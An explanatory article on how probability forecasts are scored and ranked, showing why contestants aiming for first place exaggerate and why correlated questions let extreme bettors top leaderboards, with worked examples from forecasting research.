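# How extreme-betting forecasters can top leaderboards when questions resolve late and together

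## How probability forecasts are scored and ranked

A probability forecast is an estimate of the chance that an event will happen. Forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and AI benchmarks rank people and programs by how well their forecasts match what happens. In these rankings, a forecaster can have a worse expected score than a rival and still be more likely to finish first.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how more extreme forecasts can top a leaderboard. A hidden fair coin determines whether all the questions in a contest have a 2/3 chance of resolving Yes or all have a 1/3 chance. One forecaster always answers 2/3, another always answers 1/3, and an honest forecaster, who can't see the coin, always answers 1/2. The honest forecaster has the best expected score of the three, but if the contest is long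 enough, one of the other two almost certainly wins.

In a forecasting tournament, entrants answer the same questions and the organisers rank them by score. One example, given by Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), is the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament that awarded its top 2% the title of "superforecaster". In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the current price serves as the crowd's probability. An AI forecasting benchmark puts questions to language models and publishes a table of their scores. On one such benchmark, ForecastBench, several systems now do about as well as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

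### Two ways to score a forecast

The simplest questions to forecast have yes-or-no answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known, and forecasts on it can then be scored.

The most widely used score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper from the US Weather Bureau. Count Yes as 1 and No as 0. The Brier score is then the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is Yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is No. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the score for total confidence in the wrong answer, and saying 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier himself added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no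 rain", which makes his numbers twice as large as the ones in use today for yes-or-no questions.)

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is measured in nats, and higher is better, with a maximum of 0. An 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the answer is Yes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it is No. A 50% forecast scores −0.69 either way.

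The Brier and log scores mostly agree, but they differ sharply for forecasts near certainty. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score falls to minus infinity if a forecaster gave zero probability to what happened. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a large forecasting site that bases all its scores on the log score, calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 if they are right and loses them 2.3 if they are wrong. Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so nobody there can reach minus infinity.

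### Why honesty is best for someone paid by score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and reports q. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is a penalty for reporting something other than p, and it is zero only when q = p. Someone who believes the probability is 80% and reports 80% expects a score of 0.16. Reporting 90% raises the expected score to 0.17, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.20.

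The expected log score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also highest when q = p. In the 80% case, an honest forecast of 80% scores −0.50 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores −0.54.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every dishonest report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard review of the subject, gives this definition. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, as are infinitely many other rules.

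Many natural-looking scores fail the test. One such score is the probability a forecaster gave to the correct outcome, so an 80% forecast scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, but 5% scores 0.80 and 0% would score 0.83 (Metaculus doesn't include the 0% case). Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, has a different defect: it gives 51% and 99% forecasts the same score. Paleka and colleagues point out that several papers on AI forecasting report it anyway.

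Brier wanted a score that would stop weather forecasters from "hedging", or writing down whatever would look good in the verification instead of what they thought would happen. He wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat his score by forecasting only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". This is correct for a forecaster who wants a good score, but not necessarily for one who wants to finish first.

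The expected penalty for a wrong probability grows with the square of the error, so an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.1² = 0.01 per question to the expected Brier score. In the biased-coin example, each question has a 1/2 chance of resolving Yes for someone who doesn't know how the coin fell. Always answering 2/3 is therefore an error of 1/6, which raises the expected Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.278. (The expected log score drops from −0.69 to −0.75.) Expected scores add up even when the questions are correlated, so the average penalty for answering as if one knew how the coin fell is still only about 0.028 per question.

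### Calibration, and why it isn't enough

People often judge forecasters by calibration instead. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the classic definition: a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events they give a 30% probability occur, and likewise for every other probability they use. Checking this takes many questions, which should be independent, because an honest forecaster can look badly calibrated if the questions all depend on one election.

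A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half the days when the second forecaster says 50%, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Their Brier scores differ, at 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

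A third forecaster says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. This forecaster is miscalibrated, since it rains on all of the "75%" days. Yet their Brier score is 0.0625, far better than that of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

Since the 1960s, meteorologists have sorted days into bins, one for each probability the forecaster used, and written the average Brier score as the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far each bin's probability is from the frequency of rain in that bin. The refinement part measures how mixed the bins are, and it is zero when every bin holds only wet days or only dry ones. The "75%" forecaster scores 0.0625 for calibration and 0 for refinement, while the one who always says 50% scores 0 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a similar split exists for every proper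 scoring rule.

Refinement, unlike calibration, requires knowledge of the world. In 1998 Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be. Foster and Hart conclude that expertise should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

Ranking forecasters by calibration can put a less-informed forecaster above a better-informed one. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of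 the five cardinals given 10% is elected, a rate of 20%, but has a better average Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

### From scores to a leaderboard

Leaderboards commonly rank forecasters by their total score across all questions. The Good Judgment Project picked its best forecasters this way, as Witkowski and colleagues note. If every forecaster answers every question, ranking by average score gives the same order.

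When forecasters choose their own questions, anyone can get an excellent average Brier score by sticking to those with obvious answers. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. ForecastBench keeps drawing new rounds of questions and ranks AI systems by an index that adjusts the Brier score for question difficulty. Epoch AI explains that the index runs from 0 to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess.

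Even when forecasters answer the same questions, the questions with probabilities near 50% largely determine their ranking. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions has an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another forecaster knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions. That forecaster averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower is better.

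One way to account for differences in question difficulty is to score forecasters against each other. Metaculus's peer score is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the same question, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give 80%, 60% and 50% to something that then happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.69, and their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a hard question can't lower everyone's peer score at once. The peer score is still proper, because forecasters can't affect the average that is subtracted from their own log score.

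Metaculus tournaments rank entrants by the sum of their peer scores. A skipped question scores zero, and questions that are highly correlated with others usually get a lower weight. Relative scores encourage people to answer only where they think they know more than the crowd, a side effect that the Alignment Forum page *Scoring Rules* mentions for Brier scores measured against the community.

In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculates how much a leaderboard position tells us about skill when questions are independent. If one forecaster correctly gives a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin and another is ten percentage points off, the worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of being ahead on Brier score after 100 tosses, and about a 2% chance after 400. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, had won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting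 tournament by an average margin of 0.002 over 64 matches. His rule of thumb is that the margin must be about 0.02 before one can be nearly certain that the winner is the best forecaster, and he concludes that he had probably been lucky.

In prediction markets, a forecaster's score is the money they make or lose. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the answer is Yes. A buyer gains 40 cents on Yes and loses 60 cents on No, so a buyer who rightly believes the chance of Yes is 80% expects to make 20 cents on each contract.

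Profit is closely linked to the log score only for traders who use Kelly betting, which means staking the fraction of their money that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. For a buyer who gives Yes a probability of 0.8 when the market gives it 0.6, that fraction is half. The buyer's wealth is multiplied by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, if the answer is Yes, and by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, if it is No. In each case, the logarithm of this factor is exactly the buyer's log score minus the market's. MacKay states the general result for a gambler and a bookmaker.

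On actual profit leaderboards, traders can stake more or less than Kelly's fraction, and their profit isn't divided by the size of the stake. Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, ranks traders by profit and loss by default, with trading volume as an option, over a day, a week, a month or all time, according to its *Get trader leaderboard rankings*. Two traders who hold the same beliefs and buy the same contract at the same price can rank far apart if one buys a hundred times as much.

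## Why aiming for first place differs from aiming for a good score

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty from forecasters who care about their expected score. In a contest with a single prize, forecasters care instead about their chance of getting the best score. These two goals can lead to different forecasts even with one question and two forecasters.

Witkowski and colleagues imagine two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to the better Brier score. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a number above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which by her own estimate raises her chance of the prize to 80%.

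The lie adds only about 0.01 to her expected Brier score, and it makes her four times as likely to win.

Her rival can do the same calculation. If he expects her to say 91%, he will want to say 92%, and so on until both say 100%. If a coin toss settles ties, each then has a 50% chance of the prize. Neither wants to lower their forecast, because a lower forecast would win only if the event did not happen. The organiser receives two forecasts of 100% from people who believe 80% and 90%.

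Adding questions doesn't automatically help. In another example from Witkowski and colleagues, everyone reports 50% on every question but the last, where a forecaster who believes 80% faces rivals who all report slightly more, up to 90%. The forecaster again has a 20% chance of winning by reporting honestly and an 80% chance by reporting 100%, however many questions came before. The example is contrived, since real contestants never agree exactly on every other question.

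### A small bonus is enough

Few forecasters care only about their rank. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled two forecasters who also care about their score. Each receives a payment based on a proper score, plus a bonus for beating the other, which could be money or just the satisfaction of winning. A weight sets how much each part counts. They found that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

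Even a tiny bonus for first place can make lying worthwhile. Suppose the 80% forecaster gets $1 for a perfect Brier score, nothing for the worst possible one, and a proportional amount in between. If she knows that her rival will say 90%, moving from 80% to just above 90% costs her about one cent on average and raises her chance of winning by 60 percentage points. A two-cent bonus for winning would, on average, more than cover that loss.

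This kind of exaggeration can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker can correct for it and recover calibrated probabilities, but the correction requires some idea of how much each forecaster wants to win.

The same pressure exists outside formal contests. According to *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015), a handbook chapter on economic forecasters, the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention, so coming first is much more rewarding than coming second.

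### No fixed rule for picking the winner makes honesty strictly best

A different rule for choosing the winner cannot fully fix this if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine who wins. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no such contest, called deterministic, is strictly truthful. A contest is strictly truthful if an honest report always gives a better chance of winning than any other report, whatever the forecaster believes about the events and the rivals.

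The proof works by counting. With one yes-or-no question and the rivals' forecasts held fixed, any report must either win whatever happens, win only on Yes, win only on No, or never win. There are infinitely many probabilities to report but only these four possibilities, so two different reports, say 70% and 75%, must win in exactly the same cases. Someone who believes 70% then has the same chance of winning by reporting 75%, so honesty isn't strictly better. With m questions, there are 2^m patterns of outcomes and 2^(2^m) sets of patterns on which a report could win, which is still a finite number, so the same argument applies.

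The theorem shows only that some lie does as well as the truth, not that any lie does better. If a contest always gave the prize to the first person to sign up, for example, nobody would gain by lying. But when the prize goes to the best Brier score, a lie can raise a forecaster's chance of winning from 20% to 80%. Witkowski and colleagues get around the theorem with lotteries, in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize.

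### Luck can beat the best forecaster even when everyone is honest

Contests also have trouble finding the best forecaster for a reason unrelated to lying. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments in which nobody tries to game the rules. Each has 100 questions, with true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, ten of each. There are 300 contestants. The best one knows every probability exactly, the worst is off by about 30 percentage points, and the rest are spread evenly in between. On each question, a coin toss decides whether a contestant's forecast is too high or too low by their usual error. (Forecasts stop at 0% and 100%.)

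In one-on-one comparisons, the perfect forecaster beat someone with a 10-point error 87% of the time and someone with a 20-point error 99% of the time. But in the full tournament, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won.

This happens because the best forecasters all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so as a group they have little more chance of winning than one of them would alone. Contestants with errors of about ten points do worse on average, but their errors differ, and among so many people a few will have erred mostly in the direction of what actually occurred.

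Aldous gives a simpler version, similar to MacKay's example, with 100 tosses of a fair coin. The perfect forecaster, who says 50% each time, has a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1. One such rival has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 100 rivals guessing independently, the chance that none does is less than one in a million.

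The paradox depends on the best contestants being extremely good. Aldous also tried fields in which the errors ran from 5 to 35 points, from 10 to 40, and from 15 to 45. More accurate contestants soon became more likely to win again, but the winners were still less concentrated among the most accurate than one might guess. He concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities.

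Real tournaments probably depend less on luck than Aldous's simulation does. He notes that he assumed contestants' errors are independent, whereas real forecasters look at the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. A real field of 300 therefore has less varied errors, and is less likely to include someone whose errors all happen to help. The Good Judgment Project's top performers also stayed accurate in later years, which is hard to explain if they reached the top mainly by luck, although the organisers had put them into elite teams, which may have helped.

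### How much deliberate exaggeration adds

None of the 300 contestants in Aldous's model is trying to win. *Competing in a Prediction Tournament* (den Rooijen, 2026), a bachelor's project, uses the same contestants but lets one misreport on purpose while the others stay honest. The best method it tested moves every forecast moderately away from 50%. For the perfect forecaster, the best setting changes 45% to about 40%, 25% to about 14%, and 75% to about 86%.

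These changes worsen the perfect forecaster's expected total Brier score, raising it from 16.75 to about 17.5. They also raise the forecaster's wins from 0 to 1,874 in 100,000 simulated tournaments. If all contestants had an equal chance, each would win about 333.

Less accurate contestants gained less from exaggerating. Someone with a ten-point error went from 896 wins to 1,493 with a milder version of the same method. For errors of 25 points or more, exaggeration made almost no difference or did harm. In this model, accurate contestants gain the most because their honest forecasts differ too little from those of their closest rivals to produce a winning score, while inaccurate contestants' forecasts already vary widely.

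The gains can be smaller in short contests. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament of five questions in which entrants submit probability distributions over quantities. One forecaster knows the true distributions and competes against 30 others who don't. This forecaster finishes in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% with the best distortion of one forecast, and 17.3% with the best distortion of two. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments, which leaves an error of about half a percentage point. The real gains may be slightly smaller, because Sempere and Lawsen picked the best results from many distortions.

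They also found that distorting the forecast on a single question helps much less once a tournament has about ten questions. But an entrant in a longer tournament can distort more forecasts, and in the 100-question simulations, moderately exaggerating all of them still helped.

In another simulation, Sempere and Lawsen compared several ways of playing a contest with ten yes-or-no questions. Five skilled forecasters each picked the question closest to 50% and answered either 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than anyone else. Unskilled forecasters who got lucky came next, followed by skilled forecasters who exaggerated a little on every question, and then by skilled forecasters who answered honestly.

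It makes sense for a forecaster aiming for first place to gamble on the question closest to 50%. A guess of 0% or 100% has about an even chance of earning a perfect Brier score of 0, instead of the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. Raising a forecast from 80% to 100% improves the score by only 0.04 if the event happens, which is rarely enough to overtake anyone.

### Whether many questions restore honesty

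Organisers often assume that these incentives fade when a contest has enough questions. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, call this "folklore" and tested it mathematically. (They cite Aldous's remark that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'", though Aldous was writing about expected scores there, not about winning.)

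They found that the folklore is roughly right for two well-matched rivals. When forecasting one question out of many, neither rival knows who will be ahead on the others or by how much. If that gap could plausibly take a wide range of values around zero, each extra bit of score on this question adds about the same amount to the chance of winning. Maximising the chance of winning is then almost the same as maximising the expected score, which honest forecasting does.

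This works only if the scores are random enough, each forecaster is unsure what the other will report, and neither is a clear favourite, which roughly means that each has between a 20% and an 80% chance of winning. Under these conditions, Monroe and colleagues prove a limit on how far reports will stray from beliefs. The limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so sixteen times as many questions would halve it.

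With enough questions, the condition that neither forecaster is a favourite no longer holds. If one is slightly better, the expected gap between their scores grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the spread due to luck grows only with the square root of that number. The better forecaster is therefore almost certain to win a long enough contest.

A forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to misreport in the opposite direction, towards 50%. Monroe and colleagues call this hedging and compare it to a basketball team running down the clock to protect its lead. In their model, one forecaster knows the true probability for every question and the others know nothing.

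Suppose there are 25 questions, each with a true probability of either 80% or 20%. One forecaster knows these probabilities, while uninformed rivals say 50% every time and get a total Brier score of 6.25. By reporting the true probabilities, the informed forecaster expects a score of 4.0 and has about a 95% chance of winning, losing only if nine or more questions turn out the unlikely way. Reporting 65% and 35% worsens the expected score to about 4.56 but raises the chance of winning to about 99%, because it takes eleven unlikely outcomes to lose.

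Monroe and colleagues prove that this incentive persists no matter how many questions a contest has. If everyone is roughly honest, and the leader knows sufficiently more than the rest, the leader does better by moving their forecasts halfway towards 50%. Rough honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy).

However, their result is about how far the forecasts move, not how much the leader gains. In the example above, with 100 questions instead of 25, an honest leader would win more than 99.9% of the time. Hedging would still be the better strategy, but it would raise the leader's chance of winning by less than 0.1 percentage points. So the folklore is right that a runaway leader loses very little by forecasting honestly, even though honesty isn't the best strategy.

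Monroe and colleagues think a typical contest has a group of good forecasters and a long tail of weaker ones, with no runaway leader. To win, each good forecaster has to beat the best score among all the others, which will usually owe something to luck. Being as skilled as the others isn't enough, so Monroe and colleagues expect even good forecasters to exaggerate, as some contest winners say they did. But when there are very many questions, numerical experiments revealed no way for weak forecasters to exaggerate successfully, and the researchers conjecture that none exists in the limit.

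The coin-toss example shows roughly how many questions "very many" means. Someone who is off by σ in a random direction on each of m questions can expect a total score σ²m worse than the perfect forecaster's, and the standard deviation of that gap is σ√m. The expected gap is therefore σ√m standard deviations. For a ten-point error, this is one standard deviation after 100 questions and three after 900. A five-point error takes 3,600 questions to reach three. Aldous chose 100 questions because that roughly matched the real tournaments he knew of.

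### Why the boldest forecasts rarely win

If more variation helps, the best answer in a contest with a single question can be 0% or 100%. Monroe and colleagues work out the equilibrium for two forecasters when one knows that the chance is, say, 80% and the other knows nothing. The informed forecaster reports 100%, the other picks 0% or 100% at random, and the informed forecaster wins 65% of the time.

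Making extreme forecasts is a bad strategy over many questions. In the earlier example of 100 coin tosses, Aldous estimates that the winning score among 300 contestants would be about 23. The table shows how lucky different entrants would need to be to reach that score.

| Forecast on each toss, at random | Expected total | Standard deviation | Standard deviations of luck needed for 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
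| 50% always | 25 | 0 | Impossible |
| 40% or 60% | 26 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 36% or 64% | 27 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 30% or 70% | 29 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 0% or 100% | 50 | 5 | 5.4 |

The expected penalty grows with the square of the error, while the spread of scores grows only in proportion to it. Past a certain point, extra boldness lowers the expected score by more than the added spread can make up. The error that gives the best chance of beating the honest score by t points over m questions is √(t/m), which is about 14 percentage points here. An entrant with that error has roughly a 0.2% chance of reaching 23, while someone who always says 0% or 100% has a chance well below one in a million.

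Den Rooijen's simulations fit this pattern. Rounding low probabilities to 0% and high ones to 100% helped the perfect forecaster less than moderate exaggeration did, and a contestant with a ten-point error won less often by rounding this way than by forecasting honestly.

The best strategy also depends on what everyone else does. Suppose all the entrants in a one-question contest believe an event has an 80% chance, and all but one report 100%. If the last entrant also reports 100%, everyone ties, and with ten entrants each has a 10% chance of the prize. If the last entrant reports anything lower, they win outright if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. Reporting a lower number is therefore better whenever there are more than five entrants, and an honest 80% is low enough because everyone else has exaggerated.

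Sempere and Lawsen make a similar point about contests in which only the top forecaster wins a prize. Predicting a surprising scenario can improve a forecaster's chance of winning, because if the most likely one happens, everyone else will have predicted it too. But the surprising scenario has to be plausible. In a contest with 20 equal entrants, each has a 5% chance of winning by going along with the others, so it makes no sense to bet everything on something with a 1% chance of happening.

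Being different from opponents can also help over 100 questions. When all the opponents exaggerated, den Rooijen found that exaggerating only lowered a contestant's chance of winning, and he recommends honesty in that case. When half of them exaggerated and half were honest, the perfect forecaster gained nothing by exaggerating on every question, but gained a little by exaggerating on about half of the questions, chosen at random. No contestant's chance of winning rose by more than 0.4 percentage points.

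## What happens when many questions depend on one uncertainty

The results so far about long contests treat questions as independent, like separate coin tosses, but many real questions are linked. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about politics and the economy in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the US presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates the chance of each event under a Republican president and under a Democratic one, then averages the two. A forecaster who mainly wants to come first can instead pick a winner and answer every question as if that person were already president.

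The election result is a shared uncertainty, meaning one unknown fact that affects the probabilities of many questions. A forecaster who answers those questions as if one result were certain is an extreme bettor, whether they are gambling on purpose or are overconfident.

### The biased-coin example in full

The biased-coin example is the simplest case of this, with a hidden coin setting every question's chance of Yes at either 2/3 or 1/3. Forecasters who always say 2/3 or always say 1/3 are the extreme bettors. Paleka and colleagues calculate their expected log scores per question, shown here with the average over the two cases.

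| Forecaster | Coin favours Yes | Coin favours No | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The −0.64 is (2/3) ln(2/3) + (1/3) ln(1/3), and the −0.87 is (1/3) ln(2/3) + (2/3) ln(1/3). An extreme bettor who is right about the coin beats the honest forecaster by about 0.06 nats per question, and one who is wrong loses by about 0.17. Averaged over both outcomes of the coin, betting lowers the score by about 0.06 nats per question, but whichever way the coin falls, one of the two bettors has a better expected score than the honest forecaster.

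The honest forecaster's chance of still winning depends on the number of questions. Each Yes gives the forecaster who says 2/3 a gain of ln(2/3) − ln(1/2) = 0.288 over the honest one, and each No gives them a loss of ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) = 0.405. They beat the honest forecaster if more than 58.5% of the questions resolve Yes. (With the Brier score the threshold is 58.3%, which doesn't change any of the chances below.) The forecaster who says 1/3 needs more than 58.5% to resolve No, so the honest forecaster finishes first only if the share of Yes answers is between 41.5% and 58.5%.

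With ten questions, that means exactly five Yes and five No. Whichever way the coin fell, the chance of this is 252 × (2/3)⁵ × (1/3)⁵, or about 14%. With 100 questions, the honest forecaster needs between 42 and 58 Yes answers, but the expected number is about 67 or 33, depending on the coin.

| Questions | Honest forecaster's chance of finishing first, one hidden coin | The same, if each question were an independent fair coin |
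|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 100 | 4% | 91% |
| 1,000 | under 1 in 10 million | over 99.9999% |

Each question on its own has a 50% chance of Yes in both cases. When the questions are independent, good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many of them, so honest forecasters tend to score best. But when the questions all depend on the same hidden coin flip, adding more of them only makes it clearer which way the coin fell, which helps whoever guessed right.

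The bet helps most when a forecaster has many honest rivals. Suppose ten forecasters all say 1/2 on 100 questions and draw lots for first place, so each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them switches to 2/3, that forecaster's chance rises to 48%, because they win almost every time the hidden coin favours Yes. If the questions were independent, the same switch would cut the chance to about 4%. Against a single honest rival, switching slightly lowers the chance of winning even with the hidden coin, from 50% to 48%.

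An extreme bettor also has to choose a side, and Paleka and colleagues point out that it might be better to pick the side that makes everything else easier to predict, rather than the likelier side. Suppose a single fair coin flip decides whether 25 questions each have a 90% or a 50% chance of resolving Yes, so the honest forecast for each is 70%. A bettor who correctly guesses 90% beats the honest forecaster 90% of the time, while one who correctly guesses 50% does so only 79% of the time. The expected gain in Brier score is the same in both cases, but outcomes are noisier when each question has a 50% chance.

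The biased coin is an unusually bad case for the honest forecaster because the hidden chance is never in the middle. If the hidden chance could instead be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, with all values equally likely, the honest forecaster would beat both extreme bettors about half the time in a very long contest, rather than almost never. Adding questions still wouldn't push that rate towards 100%, and rivals who said 45% and 55% would lower it.

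### How many independent questions a correlated set is worth

One way to describe this problem is to ask how many independent questions would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of any two questions. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always resolve the same way. If each outcome has variance σ², the average of n independent outcomes has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is larger, at σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. That is the variance one would get from

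n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions, which is the effective number of questions. As n grows, it approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

In the biased-coin example, the hidden chance is always 1/6 above or below 1/2, so its variance is 1/36. This is also the covariance between any two questions. Each outcome has a variance of 1/4, so the correlation r is 1/9. Ten questions therefore count as 5 independent ones, 100 count as about 8, and no number of questions counts as more than 9.

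A correlation of 1/9 is easy to overlook because learning that one question resolved Yes raises the chance of Yes on another only from 50% to about 56%. Someone who compared two questions at a time might reasonably treat them as independent, and so think that 100 questions were plenty.

The effective number of questions can still make a contest look fairer than it is. The honest forecaster would finish first 49% of the time with nine independent fair-coin questions, but finishes first only 4% of the time when the questions share this uncertainty. The formula accounts for how widely the share of Yes answers varies, but not for how it clusters around 1/3 and 2/3 and is rarely near 1/2.

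Extreme bettors win much less often when the questions depend on several separate uncertainties instead of one. If 100 questions come in ten groups of ten, each with its own hidden coin, each group counts as 5 independent questions and the whole set as 50. A bettor who picks a side for every coin then beats the honest forecaster only about 12% of the time. However, if many bettors enter with different sets of guesses, one of them will probably get most of the coins right.

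### Which kinds of dependence are fatal

Real questions are rarely all correlated to the same degree, so a single r can't describe them. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, looked for a measure of when a contest can identify a good forecaster. They start with a single event that has a 50% chance of happening. If one forecaster correctly says 50% while others say 10% and 90%, one of the others always gets the best score. A contest with many perfectly correlated questions has the same problem, because the answers are either all Yes or all No, and the organiser has in effect seen only one event.

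Correlation is less harmful when it is confined to separate blocks of questions. If m questions come in blocks of size b, with perfect correlation inside each block and none between blocks, the contest is as good as one with m/b independent questions. Adding more blocks will eventually be enough to identify the best forecaster. More questions don't help in the remaining example, which Frongillo and colleagues call random bias. It is the biased-coin example with chances of 1/4 and 3/4 instead of 1/3 and 2/3.

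A set of questions can have more randomness in its outcomes than another set and still be worth fewer independent questions. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and adds up over independent tosses. A thousand even-odds questions in perfectly correlated blocks of ten have an entropy of 100 bits and are worth 100 independent questions. A thousand questions in the biased-coin example have an entropy of about 919 bits but are worth at most nine. Most of the entropy in the biased-coin example comes from the luck of individual questions, which is no evidence of whether 1/2 was a good forecast.

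Frongillo and colleagues propose a measure called (b, c)-block correlation. Each question has a block of at most b questions, including itself, whose outcomes can affect its probability by any amount. Learning all the outcomes outside the block must change that probability by less than c. Blocks can overlap, so the definition also fits a sequence of events, such as daily stock prices, in which each outcome depends strongly on its neighbours and only weakly on the distant past.

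Independent questions have b = 1 and c = 0, and separate blocks of ten have b = 10 and c = 0. In the random-bias example, a small fraction of the outcomes is enough to guess the hidden chance, which moves the probability of every other question from 1/2 to about 1/4 or 3/4. So c can't be below 1/4 unless b is nearly as large as the whole set. In the biased-coin example, the limit is 1/6.

Frongillo and colleagues suggest elections to the US House of Representatives as a realistic case. Each state forms a block, because a ballot measure or a governor's race can affect turnout across the whole state, and c covers national swings. They prove that a contest called Multiplicative Weights, which picks its winner by a weighted lottery, finds a good forecaster if c is small enough and there are enough questions. The number of questions their proof requires grows with b². California elects 52 representatives,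 so b would be 52 and the guarantee would require about 2,700 times as many questions as for independent questions, but there are only 435 House races. The proof covers the worst case, so a real contest might need fewer, but national swings would also have to be small.

### How strongly US states move together

In presidential elections, opinion in different states tends to move together. In *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) used polls, economic data and Polymarket prices to estimate how opinion moved in ten competitive states during the 2024 campaign. Two underlying factors explained about 94% of the movement. One was a steady trend towards the Democrats, and the other seemed to reflect the popularity of the Democratic candidate.

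On 25 October, their model gave Kamala Harris a 12% chance of winning Pennsylvania, 24% in Wisconsin and 17% in Nevada. In the simulations where she won Pennsylvania, she also won Wisconsin every time and Nevada about 80% of the time. One state's result could therefore shift another's probability by more than 60 percentage points, so these states would have to go in more or less the same block.

Chernov and colleagues then reran the election with the same chance of winning each state but no correlation between states. Harris's average number of electoral votes stayed at 240, but the standard deviation fell from 26.4 to 13.4, and Donald Trump's chance of winning rose from 84% to 97%. A forecaster who overlooked the correlation would therefore have been much more confident with no additional evidence.

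Based on these standard deviations, correlation made the variance about 3.9 times as large, so the ten states varied roughly as much as 2.6 independent ones would have. This estimate probably overstates the dependence a little, because the simulation left out state-specific movements.

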